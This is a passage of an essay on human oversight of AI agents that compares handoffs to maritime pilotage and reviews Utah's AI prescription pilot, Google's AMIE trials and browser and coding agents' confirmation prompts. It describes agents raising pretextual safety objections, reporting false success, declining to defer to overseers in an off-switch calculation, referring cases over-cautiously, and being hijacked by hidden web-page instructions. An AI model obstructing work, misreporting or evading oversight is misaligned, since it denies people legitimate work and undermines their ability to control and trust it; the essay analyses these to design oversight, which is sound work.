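**If the engineer acts directly**, the agent loses its access and the engineer types the commands. The engineer doesn't have to trust the agent to obey orders or report truthfully. The agent is also free to watch for mistakes, like a ship's master who isn't steering. The hospital could give the agent time to raise a concern by delaying every irreversible command by a minute unless the engineer confirms it.

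The drawback is that the engineer has to be good at every part of the job. In the example, the agent is better at database work, and an engineer converting thousands of records by hand in the middle of the night will probably make mistakes that the agent wouldn't. Twenty false alarms an hour from the agent would also make things worse, since the engineer would soon stop reading them. This design suits short jobs and any job where the engineer has reason to distrust the agent.

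**If the engineer directs and the agent executes**, the arrangement is closest to pilotage. It combines the engineer's knowledge of the wards with the agent's skill, and the conversion proceeds only if both take part. It also gives the agent the most opportunity to obstruct. A maintenance company could train its agent to find safety objections to any order that would take longer than planned. The hospital can guard against this by listing the permitted grounds for refusal and comparing refusals across suppliers. The agent might also misunderstand an order, or carry out a different one and report success. The Panama Canal requires a ship's engine room crew to record each order and its time as it arrives, and to hand over the record after an accident. The hospital's log could likewise show each of the engineer's orders beside the command the agent ran.

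**If the engineer only approves a plan**, the agent carries it out alone. This takes far less of the engineer's time, so one engineer could cover many jobs. AI companies use a version of this arrangement when people make the final decision to release a model that agents helped to build. The engineer has a veto, which an adviser lacks, but the agent still directs the work. Canada's Royal Commission on Pilotage would not have called this engineer a pilot, because it reserved the term for someone entrusted with a ship's navigation. The engineer can block only the dangers that the plan reveals, and people who review an AI system's proposals tend to approve them too readily.

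The agent should ask for approval again if anything departs from the approved plan, for example if a cabinet rejects the new format. If a plan is rejected, the agent should resubmit it only when it has new information, and only to the same engineer if possible. Otherwise it could keep asking until someone approved the plan out of fatigue.

The second design is probably the best of the three for a job as long as the dispensing conversion, but approval could be enough for a single change that the hospital can easily reverse.

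### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when an agent has its own incentive to let a person make the final decision. The robot in their game can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to let it act or switch it off. They showed that the robot has an incentive to wait if it is unsure what the human wants and treats the human's choice as evidence of those wants. The incentive weakens if the human makes mistakes.

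A small example shows how much. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The agent can't tell which, and switching off is worth 0. If it acts alone, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A perfect overseer would allow the good action and block the bad one, which raises the expected value to 6. Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The value of deferring becomes:

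0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is greater than 2 only when e is below 0.4. An overseer who is wrong a third of the time is still worth consulting because the agent itself is very unsure.

With these payoffs, the threshold always equals the probability the agent assigns to the action being bad, so it falls as the agent grows more confident. An agent that is 99 percent sure of its plan would gain from deferring only if the overseer errs less than 1 percent of the time. That is reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified. But the hospital's agent is confident because nobody told it about the microgram cabinets, so by its own calculation it should ignore the engineer even though the engineer is right.

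The example also assumes that the overseer's two kinds of mistake are equally likely. If the engineer instead approves every action, good or bad, the expected value is 2, the same as if the agent had acted alone, and the hospital gains nothing by paying for an engineer.

If a bad action loses 1,000 instead of 10, acting alone has an expected value of −394, which is worse than deferring to even a very poor overseer. The agent can also switch itself off and lose nothing. Deferring is worth 6 − 406e, so it is better than switching off only if the overseer errs less than about 1.5 percent of the time. If the engineer errs more often than that, the hospital should leave the old software running.

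The overseer in the game can only allow an action or block it, whereas a pilot can choose a different course. A perfect engineer who could replace every harmful plan with a safe one worth +10 would raise the expected value to 10 instead of 6. This favours letting the engineer direct the agent rather than only approve its actions, although it assumes that a safe plan exists and that the engineer can find it.

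The game also assumes that the agent is trying to serve the person who holds the switch. The hospital's agent works for the maintenance company, which in an earlier example bore only 5 percent of the loss from an accident. If the company bears that share of the harm from a bad action but gets the full benefit of a good one, having the agent act alone is worth 5.8 to it, and having the agent defer to a perfect overseer is worth 6. The company would then gain from deferring only if the engineer erred less than about 3 percent of the time, while everyone together would gain at any error rate below 40 percent. An agent that served the company's interests would therefore often choose not to wait, so the hospital needs a lock that doesn't depend on the agent's choice.

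## Who qualifies as the expert, and who earns an exemption

How well the hospital's lock works depends on who is allowed to open it. Pilotage authorities decide who qualifies by licensing pilots. Many also let experienced masters earn the right to sail without a pilot, which raises the question of whether an AI agent could earn a similar exemption from handing over control.

### How a pilot qualifies

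Pilot candidates are already competent ship's officers when they apply. Bouyssou Chen, drawing on requirements in British Columbia and Maryland, describes a route in which they train at a maritime academy and usually spend four or five years at sea as licensed navigating officers. They also take a course in how a bridge team shares work and information. Physical ability counts too, because pilots climb a rope ladder between two moving ships.

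Successful candidates serve as apprentices and then take a licensing examination. Those who pass first receive a limited licence, which covers only ships below a set length, so their early mistakes happen on smaller ships. They become full pilots after a certain number of years.

The authority keeps some control over pilots after licensing them. The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 363-116*, the state's pilotage rules, includes health requirements, sanctions for drug and alcohol offences, and disciplinary and corrective actions. Australia also checks the proficiency of pilots returning from a long absence.

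Some licences demand much less. At the time of the National Academies' review, *Minding the Helm*, the US federal licence required sea service, repeated trips over the route and a test of knowledge. It didn't require a test of practical piloting skill or training in emergency ship-handling, and officials looked at a pilot's performance only after an accident. *Minding the Helm* explains that the federal rules were never meant to produce independent experts.

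### Who picks the pilot and sets the fee

The shipowner pays for the pilot, but American state laws don't let the owner choose one or bargain over terms, so that pilots stay independent. Quick complains that shipping managers tend to see pilotage as one more service to buy and manage.

Washington State sets pilotage rates for Puget Sound by regulation. It also has a procedure by which a shipping company can ask not to be sent certain pilots. This gives a company with a real grievance a way to raise it, but it would weaken pilots' independence if companies could use it against any pilot who had delayed a ship for safety.

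### The dispute over competition

The case for competition is that ships must buy pilotage by law, so a pilots' association with no rivals has little reason to cut its fees or answer complaints. Its members may also earn more if they keep their numbers down. Competing providers might charge less and work harder to keep ships moving.

IMPA, the international pilots' association, argues the opposite in Maritime Professional's *IMPA Makes the Case Against Competition in Maritime Pilotage* (2026). Each competitor needs its own boats, pilots and training, so total costs rise. Competitors also have an incentive to save on training, and they may leave unprofitable work undone. IMPA gives figures from places that introduced competition:

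- In one, fees have doubled since 2018, and ships have 41 times as many incidents per port call as the average worldwide.
- In a second, areas with competing providers account for 60 percent of the safety incidents on piloted ships.
- In a third, the main provider's efficiency has fallen by 9 percent.

Outsiders can't check IMPA's figures because it doesn't name these places, and its members would lose work to competitors. The 60 percent means little without the competitive areas' share of traffic. If they handled 70 percent of piloted ships, they would be the safer ones. The 41-fold figure is so large that differences in waters or incident reporting may explain part of it, and IMPA gives no rate from before competition began. Fees that double in eight years rise about 9 percent a year, which is a poor result for a policy meant to lower prices, but IMPA doesn't say how fast fees rose elsewhere.

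Alaska and Florida are better evidence than unnamed examples. Both states tried competition between pilots and now prohibit it. Pilots may have lobbied for the bans, but both states had at least experienced competition before banning it.

IMPA also cites a 2023 economic study that found every dollar spent on well-regulated pilotage returns $60 in safety and efficiency. That figure doesn't show how much competition would change the return. If it is roughly right, price matters much less than quality. Halving the fee would save 50 cents per dollar spent, less than the 60 cents lost if the benefits fell by 1 percent.

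A regulator can lower high pilotage fees without competition by examining pilots' costs and setting the rate. The same would work for the hospital, where the maintenance company could pay a fixed fee for the engineer's time, with no right to choose a different engineer who finishes sooner.

### Masters who sail without a pilot

An exemption certificate lets a master who has shown knowledge of a pilotage area pass through it without a pilot. It suits masters who enter the same port every week and would otherwise pay for a pilot each time. There can be few candidates. Canada's Atlantic region held at least 10 to 14 certificate examinations a year, according to a 2019 statement on openparliament.ca.

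The Australian state of Victoria expects masters applying for a pilotage exemption to train on observer trips. Safe Transport Victoria's *Training and Certification for Pilot Exempt Masters* (2024) defines an observer trip as a training passage on the bridge of a ship in the charge of a pilot or an already exempt master. Learning from an exempt master is convenient, but applicants could pick up bad habits that no pilot has seen.

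An exemption can also stop applying when conditions become dangerous, as the waivers on Canada's Pacific coast do.

Norway has published accident counts for sailings that required pilotage, split by whether the ship had a pilot or a navigator with an exemption certificate. The table combines figures from Statistics Norway's *The Norwegian Coastal Administration*, its later *Ship accidents on sailings with required pilotage by type of pilotage fulfilment*, and an update to 2016.

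| Years | Accidents with a pilot | Accidents with a certificate holder | Certificate holders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | 23 | 66 | 74% |
| 2012–2013 | 12 | 31 | 72% |
| 2014–2016 | 22 | 25 | 53% |
| All eight years | 57 | 122 | 68% |

Certificate holders had about 2.1 times as many accidents as pilots. But the tables don't give the number of sailings, and if certificate holders made three times as many sailings as pilots, their accident rate was lower. Even accident rates would be hard to compare fairly, because pilots probably get more of the unfamiliar ships and crews. According to the National Academies, a US comparison of state-licensed and other pilots was similarly limited because it had no direct data on relative safety and had to infer accident rates from a substitute measure.

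### Choosing an overseer for an AI agent

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires competent oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires the deployer, usually the operator, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

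These articles require a capable overseer but let the deployer choose who it is. The same rule in pilotage would let the shipowner appoint the pilot. If the maintenance company chose the hospital's overseer, it could appoint its own database specialist, who would meet a general standard of competence but know nothing about the microgram cabinets.

The health authority could avoid this by requiring a test of local knowledge, meaning facts that an equally skilled outsider with the manuals wouldn't know. A candidate might have to name the wards with unusual cabinets, the programs that read the dispensing database and the times when nobody may touch it. Someone at the hospital would have to help write the questions. The engineer should take a new test after any large change in equipment, because a hospital's cabinets can change faster than a river's channel.

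Skills also fade. An engineer who directs a conversion twice a year gets little practice, and a good agent makes real emergencies rarer. Every few months, the hospital could plant a fault in a duplicate database, run a rehearsal on it, and suspend the licence of any engineer who repeatedly missed such faults.

Finding the next engineer may be harder. Pilots spend years on ordinary ships before they apply, but if an agent does all the routine server work, junior engineers have nothing to learn on. A Japanese accident investigator told Bouyssou Chen that Japan is already short of pilots and that many of them are elderly. The hospital may need to keep some routine jobs for juniors even though the agent would do them faster.

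### Utah's graduated exemption

Utah is testing something close to an exemption certificate for AI. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using an AI system there to renew prescriptions, a job the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The trial covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system is not allowed to start or change a treatment, or to renew controlled substances.

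The rule is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
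3. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

In every phase, the system must pass difficult cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one.

Press reports described a stricter rule than the one in the agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) attributed a similar rule to the company. The agreement sets a single total of 250 patients for the whole list, an average of about 1.3 per drug. The list covers at least nine drug classes, so the average class would get fewer than 30 patients. The system could finish the first phase without handling a single patient on one of the blood thinners.

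The agreement also lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no score the system must reach. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce's reply to critics, requires "consistent safety" before the second phase, which leaves officials to decide what is safe enough.

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two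 found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. The system referred the remaining 28 percent of requests to a physician, who considered 31 percent of these referrals too cautious.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had also given the state its own analyses of cases where the system and the physicians disagreed, in which it rated no reported case above "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale of medical risk. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

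These results are encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, as if a shipping company's officers had examined its masters. The state has since started an independent review. Doctronic's physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's new kidney disease appears only in a hospital record that the AI did not have, the physician may also approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement.

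The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges this gap. Doctronic's system checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, which lacks laboratory results, recent diagnoses and doctors' notes. The office conceded that this missing information matters most in chronic disease, the main subject of the trial programme. It still recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and that the company record why any patient refused.

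The office had reasons for not going further. By one estimate, 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement might exclude the people who most need the service. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Patients also come to harm when they run out of medicine. For riskier drugs, the office proposed taking flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, off the list and requiring physician visits and current laboratory results for patients on certain blood thinners.

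Doctors objected to both how the programme began and its design. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of it only after launch and called for its immediate suspension, because each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement. The state refused, pointing out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but it later set up a joint working group with the board. The American College of Physicians opposes letting an AI system approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The state had consulted medical specialists beforehand, but this gave them less power than a vote would have. The arrangement resembles a port leaving pilots' licences to a panel of marine engineers, which would be unwise.

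Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved tool without an equally rigorous new review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after learning that some referrals were too cautious. That might help patients, but the physicians' reviews would then apply only to an earlier version of the system.

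### How many supervised cases are enough

Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake in a fraction p of cases. The chance of n cases in a row without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

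| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a perfect first phase in Utah would therefore show only that the failure rate was probably below 1.2 percent. At that rate, 20,000 renewals a year would include 240 dangerous ones. A system that failed 1 percent of the time would still have an 8 percent chance of getting through 250 cases without a mistake. For a single class of drug with 30 cases and no failures, the bound is 10 percent, which is nearly useless. A programme that covers fewer classes of drug has more cases per class for the same total, so it can set a tighter bound for each. Utah's second agreement, with Legion, covers only non-controlled maintenance psychiatric drugs, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

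The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If they catch only half, the upper bound for 250 cases doubles to 2.4 percent. In Utah, for about 3 percent of recommended renewals, neither physician found the decision appropriate on the information available. Most of these cases may have been harmless requests for a blood test, but if 8 cases in 250 were real failures, the upper bound would be nearly 6 percent.

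The third phase would be slow to reveal rare mistakes. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one dangerous error each month, physicians checking 10 percent of renewals would see such an error about once every ten months. Checking riskier drugs more often would find more errors for the same effort.

In the hospital example, handing over stopped being worthwhile once the agent's accident probability fell below 0.17 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below that threshold would take about 1,760 supervised conversions without an accident, or about 2,800 with one accident. No single hospital will ever do that many. Forty hospitals using the same agent could reach 1,760 with 44 each, but the pooled results would measure the agent's average accident rate across all forty, and it might still fail at one with unusual cabinets.

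Ship masters don't make thousands of supervised trips before they earn an exemption. Twenty trips without an incident would show only that a master's incident rate is probably below about 15 percent per trip, which is weak evidence on its own. But the pilotage authority can also rely on the master's general licence, an examination, and long experience of how human officers go wrong. Regulators have much less experience of how AI agents fail, so they have more reason to ask for a long record.

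### An exemption for the hospital's agent

The health authority could still grant the agent a narrow exemption. It might cover one version of the agent, at one hospital, for changes to adult wards that the engineer can reverse before the next drug round. Because a failure would do little harm, a record shorter than 1,760 conversions would be enough. The children's ward would stay inside the mandatory handoff zone.

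Before granting an exemption, the authority should examine the agent on the same local facts as the engineer. The exam would catch an agent that answered "milligrams" for every cabinet after one question instead of after hundreds of conversions. Someone the maintenance company doesn't pay should judge the supervised cases, using the hospital's records as well as the agent's.

The exemption should lapse when the hospital buys new cabinets or the company changes the agent. But companies update agents often, so restarting the count after every small update would make the exemption useless. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun the earlier conversions on duplicate databases and then have the engineer supervise a smaller number of live ones. If the new version did anything dangerous that the old one hadn't, it would have to qualify again from the beginning.

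## AI systems that already require a specialist, and how they perform

Clinics, insurers and software companies already run AI systems that must bring in a person at a set point. That person is a licensed specialist in some systems and simply the user in others. The best evidence on whether a specialist improves the result comes from medicine.

### A physician who approves every diagnosis

Google's AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, interviews patients by text and suggests what may be wrong with them. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version called g-AMIE, which is allowed to ask questions but not to give individual medical advice, defined as a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. The type of action defines this handoff zone, and every case eventually enters it.

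Once g-AMIE has enough information, it ends the conversation, writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them if needed, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient. This is the third design for the hospital, in which the expert approves a plan.

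A separate component screens each reply before the patient sees it and tries up to three times to remove any medical advice. Vedadi and colleagues added it because worried patients ask for a diagnosis and a system tuned to be helpful may give one. Like the hospital's lock, it sits outside the part of the system it restrains. But it has to interpret language, and what counts as individual advice is not always clear. Three people who labelled earlier AMIE conversations agreed on this only 80 percent of the time.

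In the trial, actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case ran three times: once with g-AMIE, once with a physician who had only a few years of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, professionals who often work under a physician's supervision. All three worked under the same ban on giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then oversaw the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and another 19 graded the results.

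| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Top diagnosis was correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Overseer approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 17% | 20% |

The graders also rated the overall quality of 68 percent of the finished cases as good when g-AMIE had taken the history, compared with 35 and 43 percent for the two human groups. Overseeing g-AMIE took a physician about 40 percent less time than a full consultation by text, though this is a rough estimate because the consultation times came from an earlier study.

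The human groups were at a disadvantage because they had no training in text consultations under such a ban, and physicians in particular are used to telling patients what they think. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

### Whether the overseers' edits helped

Across all three groups, the overseeing physicians thought about 40 percent of the sections they read needed a clinically significant change. But in g-AMIE's 60 cases, their edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 and made it worse in 13. They improved 12 of the early-career physicians' diagnoses, which had more room for improvement. So on diagnosis alone, handing over g-AMIE's cases would fail the expected-loss rule, which requires the expert to be safer than the agent.

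The overseers were better at correcting facts. g-AMIE's notes sometimes misstated what the patient had said. In one case, g-AMIE left out a pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that overseers consistently corrected invented details, which they could check against the transcript. This supports giving the hospital's engineer a log that the agent can't edit.

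A diagnosis is harder to check, and these physicians had little to add because they had never met the patient and had no information about them that g-AMIE lacked. In interviews, they complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. They also made some edits for other reasons, such as shortening a note or making it suitable for billing, which the graders may not have valued.

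This trial can't measure automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, because the overseers didn't know which notes came from a machine. They approved g-AMIE's messages exactly as often as those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Their readiness to approve may therefore come more from reading somebody else's plausible draft than from trusting machines. The graders endorsed the overseers' decisions in only half of g-AMIE's cases. When they didn't, it was mostly because they thought the notes still needed different edits.

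### One hundred real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with urgent but non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. This version could mention possible diagnoses, worded as topics to raise with the clinician.

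A physician watched each chat live over a video call and could stop it if the patient might harm themselves or others, if the AI caused serious distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked. A different clinician, who had AMIE's transcript and summary, then saw the patient and decided on the diagnosis and treatment. Only the handoff to the second clinician was mandatory, because that appointment was due to go ahead whether or not anything had gone wrong.

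The supervising physicians did not stop any of the 100 chats. They added a remark on three occasions, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. By the rule of three, 100 chats without a stop are compatible with a true rate of stops of up to about 3 percent. The team switched to a faster model after the first 50 chats, so each model's record alone is compatible with a rate of up to nearly 6 percent.

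The trial excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Two of the 114 patients who started a chat had to leave when one of these subjects came up, because the reason on their booking wasn't what they wanted to discuss. A hospital that used a maintenance job's title to decide whether the job fell inside the handoff zone could misclassify it in the same way.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of the 98 cases analysed, and its first choice matched it in 56 percent. These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list first. AMIE scored somewhat higher in those cases, but that could also be because the illnesses were simpler.

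Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans. But the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. Local knowledge may be part of the reason, since the clinicians worked at the clinic and met the patient, while AMIE had only the chat and no connection to the clinic's records. Brodeur and colleagues didn't test this.

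In 27 percent of completed surveys, clinicians said they had taken over without a chance to read the transcript or summary, which research staff had to send by email. The true share could be higher, because nearly 40 percent of the surveys were not returned. Clinicians who had read the material found it helpful in 75 percent of cases, and in 57 percent they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The trial had no comparison group of patients who skipped AMIE, so it can't show whether those changes were improvements.

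The trial can't show a saving in clinicians' time either. A physician watched every chat, which is more supervision than most clinics could afford.

### Other triggers for calling a clinician

Other medical chatbots bring in people at different points. Vedadi and colleagues describe four of them.

| System | What triggers the handoff | Who responds | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo, a telehealth chatbot | Every reply | A general practitioner, within 15 minutes | Can edit replies or take over the chat |
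| K Health's intake chatbot | The end of every interview | A licensed clinician | Treats the patient and approves any prescription |
| Therabot, for mental health | A worrying conversation | A clinician, within minutes | Can take up the case with the patient |
| ASHABot, for community health workers in India | A question it can't answer | Nurse-midwives | Vote on the answer |

Mo gives the clinician the most chances to intervene, but it needs a doctor available for every conversation. ASHABot needs far fewer people, but its trigger is a form of voluntary escalation, so a confident wrong answer may never reach a nurse-midwife. Of the experts on this list, the nurse-midwives are the most like pilots, because they already supervise these health workers. ASHABot also adds their answers to its knowledge base, much as the hospital's engineer would add the microgram cabinets to the equipment register.

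### Decisions the law reserves for licensed people

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, signed into law on 1 August 2025, aims to ensure that only qualified professionals deliver therapy. It names unregulated AI systems among the providers it protects people from. According to Ceriotti and Fowler's *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*, AI may not provide therapy, but therapists may use it for administrative and supplementary tasks. Clients must give informed consent if those tasks involve their information.

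Illinois defines its zone by subject matter. An AI system must never have control of therapy, so there is no handoff at the zone's boundary. The rule is hard to apply because somebody has to decide when a chat about a bad week at work becomes therapy, and a general-purpose chatbot may be well into the conversation by then.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to refuse or change a doctor's request for treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A health insurer's staff can approve requests, so the insurer can use software to speed up approvals, but not to make those refusals or changes.

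This one-sided rule makes sense because an insurer saves money by refusing care, and the patient suffers if the refusal is wrong. When the insurer approves a request, a doctor who knows the patient has already asked for the treatment.

Requiring a specialist could itself cause harm if the insurer had too few of them and requests piled up. California limits such delays with deadlines of five business days for standard requests and 72 hours for urgent ones, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). State regulators audit denial rates and can fine insurers for missing deadlines or misusing AI.

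The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored the bill that became the law, according to the California State Senate. The physicians had a reasonable case, but they also had an interest in continuing to make the decision themselves.

The clause on refusals requires the reviewer to be competent but doesn't require independence from the insurer. A physician on the insurer's payroll could sign software-drafted refusals one after another. A regulator might not detect this from denial rates, and would learn more from how long each review took and how often the physician disagreed with the software.

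### Agents that return the browser to the user

Computer-using agents operate a web browser much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI released one called Operator in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that without safeguards the agent made 13 errors on 100 typical tasks. Eight were easy to reverse. The rest included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

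OpenAI's main remedy was to train Operator to ask for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email. On a test set of 607 tasks, it asked in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. On some sites, such as email services, a "watch mode" also paused the task if the user looked away or stopped responding. OpenAI also trained Operator to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions.

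Later versions asked more reliably where the stakes were highest. The next Operator model asked before every financial transaction in OpenAI's tests, and so did its successor, ChatGPT agent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). But ChatGPT agent refused only 89 percent of the high-stakes financial tasks it should have refused, down from 98 percent for the previous model. Trained behavior can weaken from one version to the next, which is a good reason to have a control outside the agent that can block its actions.

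Google's Chrome browser has a fixed trigger of this kind. Its agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens certain banking or medical sites, which Chrome identifies from a set list, according to 9to5Google. The list works even if the agent sees nothing unusual about a site. This matters because, as Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, a web page can contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent, and a hijacked agent can't be trusted to ask for confirmation.

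Some AI agents hand certain steps to the user. Chrome's agent may ask the user to take over to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. ChatGPT agent stops at a login page and gives the user control of its browser. It takes no screenshots during this time, which protects passwords, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*. The user then returns control, and the agent tries to continue from where it stopped.

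This protects the user's privacy, but the agent does not get a proper handback. If the user changes a delivery address while in control, the agent has no record of the change and must infer it from the next page it sees.

Takeovers can also fail for mundane reasons. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, launched in July 2026 (MacRumors, *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models*, 2026), asks the user to confirm bookings and payments one by one, Notebookcheck reports. But in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer describes being asked to take over and finding the controls frozen. The older ChatGPT agent sometimes carried on if the user didn't answer a request for feedback, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Carrying on may be harmless when the question is about the colour of a chart, but not when the agent is about to enter a zone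 where it must hand over control.

The person who takes over is seldom a specialist. Users have some local knowledge, such as which shoes they wanted and which Maria the email was for, and they have the right to spend their own money. But few people who accept terms of service could explain them. Google nonetheless makes the user responsible for the agent's actions, including its mistakes. These handoffs usefully secure the user's consent, but they don't add expertise that the agent lacks.

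### How closely people read what they approve

OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 percent. If the agent asks for confirmation 92 percent of the time, users would have to catch nearly every mistake they are shown for that estimate to hold, but evidence from coding agents suggests that users often miss them.

Users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test for this, Anthropic ran an experiment through a research vendor with 1,053 professional testers, who were hired for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command.

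The testers caught dangerous commands 13.6 percent of the time. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying attention to what they are approving.

If Operator's users were as inattentive as these testers, confirmations would prevent only about 13 percent of the harm, instead of OpenAI's figure of 90 percent. Users would probably do better than the testers, since a wrong name on an email is easier to spot than a harmful command among dozens of technical ones, but 90 percent still looks like a best case.

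Anthropic also tested an automatic check, which it calls auto mode, on the same commands. It blocked 89 percent of them. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

The company has a commercial interest in that result, because customers get more work from an agent that doesn't stop to ask. The testers were also working in an unfamiliar environment where nothing they cared about was at risk. Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. That comparison is more realistic, but people who choose manual approval may be doing different work.

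Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

People seem to read plans more carefully than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, 13 times the rate for single commands. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but the hospital's engineer is still more likely to notice a mention of the children's ward in a one-page plan than in the fiftieth command of the night.

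An automatic check wouldn't solve the hospital's problem either. Auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. It might block a command to delete the dispensing database, but the dose conversion would look like ordinary maintenance. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Skill, local knowledge, accountability and independence

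A specialist can contribute average skill, local knowledge, accountability for the decision, and independence. The studies mainly measured average skill, which is how often the person gets an ordinary case right. Independence here means freedom from the operator's pressure and from undue influence by the agent's answer.

| Study | Average skill | Local knowledge | Accountability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
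| Vedadi and colleagues | Measured | None, because the patients were invented | Overseers acted as if responsible | Overseers read a proposed diagnosis first |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Measured | Present, but mixed with skill | Real, but its effect not measured | Most clinicians who replied had read AMIE's list |
| Anthropic | Measured on one dangerous command each | Little, because the test environment was new to them | None for real damage | Not tested |

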